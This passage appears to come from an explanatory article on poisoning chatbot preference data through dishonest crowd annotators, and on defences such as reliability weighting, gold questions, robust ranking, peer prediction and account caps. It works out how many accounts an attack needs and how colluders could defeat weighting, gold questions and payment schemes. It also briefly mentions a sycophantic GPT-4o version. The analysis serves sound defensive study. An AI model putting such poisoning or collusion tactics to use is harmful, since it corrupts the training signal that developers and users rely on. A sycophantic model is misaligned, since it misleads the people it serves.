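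A crowd worker who receives finished pairs of responses can only mislabel them. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could register as an annotator on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or bribe existing annotators. But the attacks that need very few flipped labels depend on picking the most effective pairs from the whole dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues selected about 212 pairs out of 42,537. If a platform assigns pairs at random, annotators who do 1% of the work will see about two of those 212.

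These annotators could still poison pairs indiscriminately, and poisoning 1% of a dataset would take few people. In a dataset of 42,537 comparisons, 1% is about 425. The number of annotators needed depends on how many comparisons each one labels, so the table uses three assumed workloads. Its figures are based on one judgment per comparison and annotators who falsify every label.

| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators needed for 1% of 42,537 | For 5% of 42,537 | For 1% of 330,000 |
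|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 43 | 66 |
| 200 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

One attacker with three accounts could therefore supply 1% of the smaller dataset at 200 comparisons per account. If only one pair in ten involves the subject the attacker cares about, and the attacker judges the others honestly, the same number of false comparisons requires 22 accounts instead of three.

A 1% share would probably achieve little without a trigger or a narrow target. The random flips by Wang and colleagues, which covered 5% of the data, are the best guide to what crowd workers could do. Judging by the unpoisoned reward model, the shorter answer should have won about 58% of the time, so annotators who always chose the longer answer would falsify only about 58% of their labels. To falsify 5% of 330,000 labels, they would have to judge about 28,000 comparisons, which is the work of roughly 140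 people judging 200 each. This would make the chatbot's answers about 11 tokens longer.

None of these papers reports a case of someone poisoning a deployed chatbot through comparisons or user ratings. As an example of the risks of learning from users, Hillel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that a version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic, but they do not describe this as an attack. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because poisoned reward models in several of the experiments passed ordinary accuracy tests. The experiments are also weak evidence that such attacks would succeed in practice, because most used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

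## Defences for crowdsourced comparisons

Developers and leaderboard operators can limit the harm from false comparisons without proving that anyone lied. Each defence relies on an assumption about annotators and resembles something that rating systems or tournaments already do.

| Defence | What it assumes | Similar practice in games |
|---|---|---|
| Several annotators judge each comparison | Most are honest and make separate mistakes | Playing a match of several games instead of one |
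| Reliable annotators get more weight | Honest annotators agree with each other more than liars do | In Glicko-2, results against opponents with uncertain ratings count for less |
| Gold questions | Annotators cannot recognise them | Placement games against opponents of known strength |
| Fitting methods that resist false results | Honest results contradict the false ones | Elo-MMR's limit on the pull of a freak result |
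| Rewards for honesty | Annotators care about the reward | Ratings that never reward a loss |
| Limits on each account | Extra accounts are expensive | Rating floors, which work without proof of intent |

### Several annotators for each comparison

A platform can show each comparison to several people and keep the majority answer. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time.

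Collusion quickly removes this advantage. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least three of the other four are, which happens 65% of the time, less often than a single honest annotator is right. With two colluders, all three honest annotators must be right, and the figure falls to 34%. Three colluders form a majority and decide every answer.

If 10% of annotators lie and the platform assigns them at random, a majority vote of five is right 73% of the time. Larger panels are more accurate only if liars make up less than two sevenths (29%) of annotators. Above that share, a randomly chosen annotator is wrong more than half the time, so adding annotators makes the majority less accurate.

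Five labels also cost five times as much as one. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) points out that this approach needs many labels and that workers are usually paid whether or not their answers are correct. Many preference datasets therefore have only one label per pair. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a single vote.

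A cheaper compromise is to send a random tenth of the comparisons to four extra annotators, which raises the cost by 40%. This shows how often each annotator agrees with others, but it does not correct the remaining nine tenths.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for combining doctors' assessments when nobody knows the right answers. It starts from the majority answers and counts how often each person agrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Someone who agrees half the time gets no weight, and someone who agrees less often gets a negative weight, so their answers count towards the opposite choice.

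Colluders can turn this feature against honest annotators. If three of five annotators always give the wrong answer, the majority is always wrong. The colluders agree with it every time, while honest annotators who are right 70% of the time agree with it only 30% of the time. The method then counts each honest answer as evidence for the opposite.

The colluders do not need a majority. If two of the five annotators collude, the first count gives each colluder an agreement rate of 66% and each honest annotator 64%. Each repetition widens the difference, until the method rates the colluders at 100% and the honest annotators at 30%. The method assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it treats the colluders' perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy.

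Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, each annotator k has a quality η_k between 0 and 1. The chance that the annotator chooses A over B is

η_k × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) × σ(r_B − r_A).

An annotator with quality η = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. The method fits the annotators' qualities and the items' scores together. It also adds an artificial item with one win and one loss against every real item, which connects groups that would otherwise be closed pools.

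Crowd-BT makes surprising results much less influential. Suppose an annotator records a win that had a 10% chance according to the current scores. In the ordinary model, this result pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.90. In Crowd-BT, if the annotator's quality is 0.8, the strength falls to 0.21, because a mistake is more likely than a real upset. This helps against attackers who pick the most surprising results.

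Liu and colleagues use a similar formula in am-ELO. The chance that annotator k prefers A is σ(θ_k × (R_A − R_B)), where θ_k measures the annotator's ability. A θ_k near zero means the annotator chooses almost at random, and a negative θ_k means they tend to prefer the worse chatbot.

Changing the sign of every rating and every ability leaves all the probabilities the same, so the votes alone cannot determine whether a ranking is correct or reversed. Liu and colleagues therefore require the abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most annotators are responsible. When they ran the calculation without this condition from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse.

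Estimating an annotator's ability takes many votes from that person. The Arena data came from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 annotators had cast at least 50 votes, and Liu and colleagues used only the 4,321 votes from those 42. am-ELO predicted these results slightly better than Elo, scoring 0.758 against 0.749 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues then corrupted the votes of up to half of the annotators by reversing them, turning them into ties or changing them at random. Turning votes into ties hardly affected any method. In the other tests, am-ELO cut the disagreement with the original ranking to about 30% of the level under Elo. It also identified the corrupted annotators with an accuracy score of 90% to 95%. But these annotators had all their votes corrupted, and they did not try to hide it.

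A colluder who lies on only some comparisons would be harder to find. Suppose honest annotators are right 70% of the time, and a colluder is equally accurate on nine tenths of the comparisons but always lies on the rest. The colluder's overall accuracy is 63%, which reduces their weight under Dawid and Skene's method by only 37%. If two such colluders and three honest annotators judge a comparison that the colluders want to falsify, the weighted vote is right only when all three honest annotators are, which happens 34% of the time. A platform could estimate each annotator's reliability separately for each subject, but each estimate would then rest on fewer answers.

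Newer methods also estimate reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley-Terry model with a Bayesian estimate of each annotator's quality. The method starts from an assumed quality and revises it as votes arrive, so it could make better use of annotators with few votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses reliability estimates in chatbot training and prioritises pairs on which annotators agree. This should reduce ordinary noise, but colluders can also produce agreement.

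### Gold questions

A gold question is one whose answer the platform already knows, so the platform can use it to measure an annotator's accuracy without relying on other annotators. Gold questions can therefore expose a dishonest majority, and a few would be enough to show whether an am-ELO ranking is reversed.

Gold questions, which are comparisons with known answers, are less effective against someone who lies occasionally. Suppose each annotator's 200 comparisons include 20 gold questions, honest annotators get 90% of these right, and the platform investigates anyone who gets six or more wrong. It will investigate about 1% of honest annotators. An annotator who lies on a random 10% of comparisons will get 81% of the gold questions right, and the platform will investigate only 16% of these annotators.

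An attacker who recognises the gold questions can answer them correctly and lie on everything else. They may be easy to recognise, because they need a clear answer and many ordinary comparisons don't have one. An attacker who lies only on close comparisons would pass most gold questions without having to recognise them.

Colluders can also find gold questions by comparing the questions they receive. If a platform collects one label for each ordinary comparison but reuses its gold questions, any comparison that two accounts both receive must be a gold question. Suppose the platform has 100 gold questions and each account sees 20 at random. Ten cooperating accounts would identify about 62 of them. Collecting several labels for each ordinary comparison would prevent this, because ordinary comparisons would also appear in more than one account.

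Platforms can also replace gold questions often, or turn ordinary comparisons into gold questions once trusted annotators agree on them. The second approach produces more natural tests but depends on those annotators being honest.

### Rankings that tolerate false comparisons

Some ranking methods are proven to find roughly the right scores despite limited corruption. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible. It considers the ideal case in which every honest pair has been compared so often that its win rate is exact. The data then determine the true scores if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, honest pairs between the groups outnumber corrupted ones. If this fails for even one division, an attacker can make the true scores impossible to identify.

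In their example, an attacker wants to promote two of five items. The data cover seven pairs, three of which link a favoured item to one of the others. The attacker changes the win rates for those three pairs, which raises both favoured items by 218 Elo points relative to the rest. The changed results still fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a check for inconsistencies finds nothing. An attack on two weakly linked groups of chatbots works the same way.

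Less careful attacks leave contradictions in the data. If A beats B two times out of three and B beats C at the same rate, the model predicts that A beats C four times out of five. If A and C are recorded as equals, at least one of the three win rates must be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues use loops of comparisons like this one to find and remove corrupted pairs.

When the honest pairs are chosen at random, the limit on corruption is one quarter of each item's pairs. If someone divides the items into two equal groups, about half of each item's pairs cross the divide, so corrupting a quarter of all its pairs is enough to corrupt half of those that cross. The practical algorithm has a proven guarantee only for smaller shares. Real votes would also cause false alarms, because they depart from the Bradley-Terry model even when nobody cheats.

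In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) look for dishonest voters instead of corrupted pairs. They assume attackers know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate. For each item, the method asks a group of voters to compare it with the same set of other items. It then removes voters whose combined answers are far from the median if there are too many of them for honest voting to explain.

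The method's error is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the number of items grows, provided that honest voters outnumber dishonest ones, pairs are chosen at random and each pair has enough voters. No method can do this for every set of scores if at least half of the voters are dishonest. If half vote according to one set of scores and half according to another, the data look the same whichever half is honest.

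For 100 items, the proof's condition requires more than 250 voters per pair if 10% are dishonest, and more than 4,000 if 40% are. Datar and colleagues acknowledge that, with the proof's thresholds, their filter would not remove any voters until there were about 10²¹ items.

They therefore loosened the thresholds for their experiments. With 200 items and 100 votes per pair, the new method's error was about half that of Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, for four kinds of dishonest voting. When about 30% of voters reversed the true order, Rank Centrality produced a nearly random ranking. In a test based on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the new method usually did better, but the order improved only slightly.

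Most comparison datasets do not record who cast each vote, so Datar and colleagues had to use complete rankings for the sushi test. The method also requires voters to judge one chatbot against the same set of rivals, which visitors to a public voting site rarely do.

### Training on doubtful labels

These methods are hard to apply to reward models because most answers in the training data appear in only one comparison. Developers can instead reduce the influence of surprising labels, which are more often false and would otherwise change the scores most.

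*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats false labels as rare outliers. The method can correct the score gap in any comparison, but larger corrections incur larger penalties, so it corrects only labels that fit badly. This caps each label's influence on training. If the cap is 0.4, a false label that would have had an influence of 0.73 is limited to 0.4, while a true label with an influence of 0.27 keeps its full effect. The method adds negligible computation.

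*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* argues that a training method should ignore extreme outliers and proves that no earlier alignment method does. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, makes a label's influence fall back towards zero as the label becomes more surprising. It can also estimate which labels are wrong and what share of the dataset they make up. It accurately identified mislabelled pairs in datasets with known errors.

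*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that check each other's choice of training data and filter out suspicious comparisons. When 40% of the preferences were noisy, this method raised the score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, by up to 9.94 points.

All three methods depend on honest comparisons to make the false ones stand out. If a dataset has ten false comparisons in favour of a product and none against it, they are surprising at first, but the model can learn the preference without contradicting other data, and they then match its predictions. If false labels outnumber honest ones on a narrow subject, a method that ignores outliers may discard the honest ones. Two reward models trained on such data would probably learn the same bias, so checking one against the other would not reveal the mistakes. Good results on noisy labels are therefore weak evidence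 that a method can stop targeted attacks or triggers.

Developers can also filter comparisons by the features the reward model responds to. Shi and colleagues used safety-related features both to choose which labels to flip and to clean data. To clean the data, they ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the winning answer showed safe features than the losing one, then removed the lowest-ranked pairs.

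| Reward model | Safety score before | After removing the lowest-ranked 4% | After removing a random 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 96.5 | 94.3 |

Scores for ordinary chat did not fall. The safety gains are small, and removing random pairs could also change the smaller model's score by about a point. The gains did not grow steadily as Shi and colleagues removed more data, probably because the filter also discarded rare but useful examples.

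Shi and colleagues tested the filter on ordinary data, not poisoned data. The filter would probably work well against their own attack, because flipping the label of a top-ranked pair moves that pair to the bottom of the list. It would not catch false comparisons that favour a product, because its 32 features concern safety. A developer who uses this kind of filter therefore has to guess what an attacker wants to change.

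A more theoretical approach assumes that some corruption will remain. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses the data to find a range of plausible reward models instead of a single one, then trains cautiously to allow for that range. It proves that the result is close to the best possible under certain assumptions about how well the data cover the choices. In practice, though, a chatbot trained this way may avoid good behaviour that the data support only weakly.

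### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction rewards annotators for honest answers even when nobody knows the right ones. The platform compares each annotator's answers with another's and sets the payment so that answering honestly earns the most if the other annotator is also honest. Paying for agreement alone would not do this, because two annotators who always clicked on the left answer would earn the maximum.

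In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a scheme that pays annotators when they agree on a shared comparison and deducts money when their answers to unrelated comparisons agree. Two honest annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of shared comparisons. If the better answer appears equally often on the left and the right, they agree by chance on 50% of unrelated ones. With payments and deductions of one unit, each earns an average of 0.08 units per comparison. Two people who always click left earn nothing, because they always agree on both kinds of comparison and the deductions cancel the payments.

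Colluders can still beat the scheme by following a rule that depends on the answers. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared comparison but on only half of the unrelated ones. Each earns 0.50 units, six times as much as an honest annotator. Random pairing reduces these earnings because colluders are often paired with honest annotators. If the longer answer is better half the time, colluders earn less than honest annotators under random pairing when fewer than 14% of annotators collude.

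Liu and colleagues suggest that leaderboards could reward annotators in proportion to their estimated ability. This carries a similar risk, because am-ELO measures ability by agreement with the overall ranking. Annotators who could recognise the chatbots would earn the most by copying the published ranking.

Payments also do little to deter an attacker who values changing the chatbot more than the lost pay. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products could compensate its annotators for the pay they lose.

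### Making honesty the best strategy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the chatbot. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a chatbot they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Elo-MMR gives players a comparable guarantee, since losing never improves their rating.

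In one of their examples, an annotator gains by exaggerating under ordinary training. This annotator cares only about detail, and a second cares only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, and answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, the chatbot learns to give A, which has the higher total value (1 against ¾). But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their opinions on warmth cancel out and the chatbot learns to give B. The value to the first annotator then rises from ½ to ¾, and the value to the second falls from ½ to 0.

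Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that any method that fully prevents such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) can perform badly too. In the worst case, with k annotators, it achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average annotator satisfaction, or 1% with 100 annotators.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. A strategyproof method must behave like a rule that either always follows one fixed annotator or always chooses between the same two options. That annotator may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be bad. Real annotators usually agree on a lot, so the typical loss would be smaller than the worst case.

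As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of the answers. Suppose five annotators' comparisons imply weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for length. The average and the median are both 0.3. If the last annotator exaggerates enough to imply a weight of 10, the average rises to 2.2, but the median stays at 0.3. To allow for uncertainty, the method then chooses the chatbot that does best under the least favourable estimates.

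This makes the method approximately strategyproof, on the condition that training can change each feature without affecting the others. An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the best chatbot is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

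The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as more annotators take part. The second comes from estimating every annotator's preferences separately. With 10 features and 100 annotators, bringing it down to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons per annotator. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer in practice, but crowd workers who judge a few hundred pairs each fall far short of that number. The proofs also cover only rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, and a neural reward model is more complicated.

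A strategyproof method still counts harmful preferences. An annotator who wants the chatbot to praise a company gains nothing by exaggerating, but can still report that preference and have it count as one opinion. If the same person controls 51 of 100 accounts, they can determine the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues also mention methods that use payments to encourage truthful reports, but consider these often impractical.

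### Limits on each account

An operator can limit how much any one account affects the result, whether or not its owner is honest. A cap on labels per account forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. Yang and colleagues calculate the minimum number of flipped labels an attack needs, which could help a developer choose the cap. If an attack needs at least 500 flips and nobody is likely to control more than five accounts, a cap of 99 labels prevents it. The calculation is exact only for their simplified chatbot, so a developer would need a wide safety margin.

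A strict cap on comparisons per annotator makes dishonest annotators harder to detect. Am-ELO used annotators with at least 50 votes, and checking two annotators for signs of collusion takes about 50 shared comparisons. A platform could instead let people judge as many comparisons as they like but train on only a random 50 from each person. The rest would still help measure each annotator's reliability, although the platform would be paying for labels it does not train on.

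Random assignment prevents attackers from choosing the most influential comparisons or working on the same ones. Suppose 10% of annotators collude and five people judge each comparison. If the colluders could choose their work, they could put three people on one comparison in six and decide the result of each. With random assignment, less than 1% of comparisons would have three or more colluders. On public voting sites, the operator can pick the chatbots at random, but visitors write the prompts and may recognise which chatbot wrote each answer.

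Platforms can also hold back a new annotator's labels until there are enough to judge their quality, much as rating systems treat a newcomer's rating as provisional. Liu and colleagues propose this rule as part of their framework. The delay does not distort the scores when they are fitted in a batch.

Many visitors never reach the threshold, so a leaderboard with a 50-vote minimum would have ignored 87% of the votes in the Arena data used by Liu and colleagues. The rule suits paid annotation better because workers have a reason to stay. It stops throwaway accounts, but not an annotator who works honestly until reaching the threshold and then starts to lie.

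If a platform later discovers dishonest labels, it can easily refit a leaderboard without them, but a chatbot already trained on them would need retraining, which is far more expensive. A waiting period before training on new labels would therefore be useful, even for trusted annotators.

Nearly all of these defences need records that link comparisons to people. Enforcing caps requires recognising the same person across accounts, reliability models require a history of each person's answers, and removing labels later requires knowing who supplied them. A history of answers may reveal an annotator's political or religious views, especially if the prompts concern sensitive subjects. Internet addresses and typing patterns can identify the person behind a pseudonym. The monitoring of Outlier's workers has already drawn complaints.

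A platform can reduce the privacy risk by giving each annotator a random ID and keeping identity documents in a separate system. It can also delete IP addresses after checking for duplicate accounts. But if it changes the IDs every month, colluders who share only a few comparisons a month will never accumulate enough overlap to be detected. If it deletes the IDs after training, it can no longer remove a dishonest annotator's labels from the next training run.
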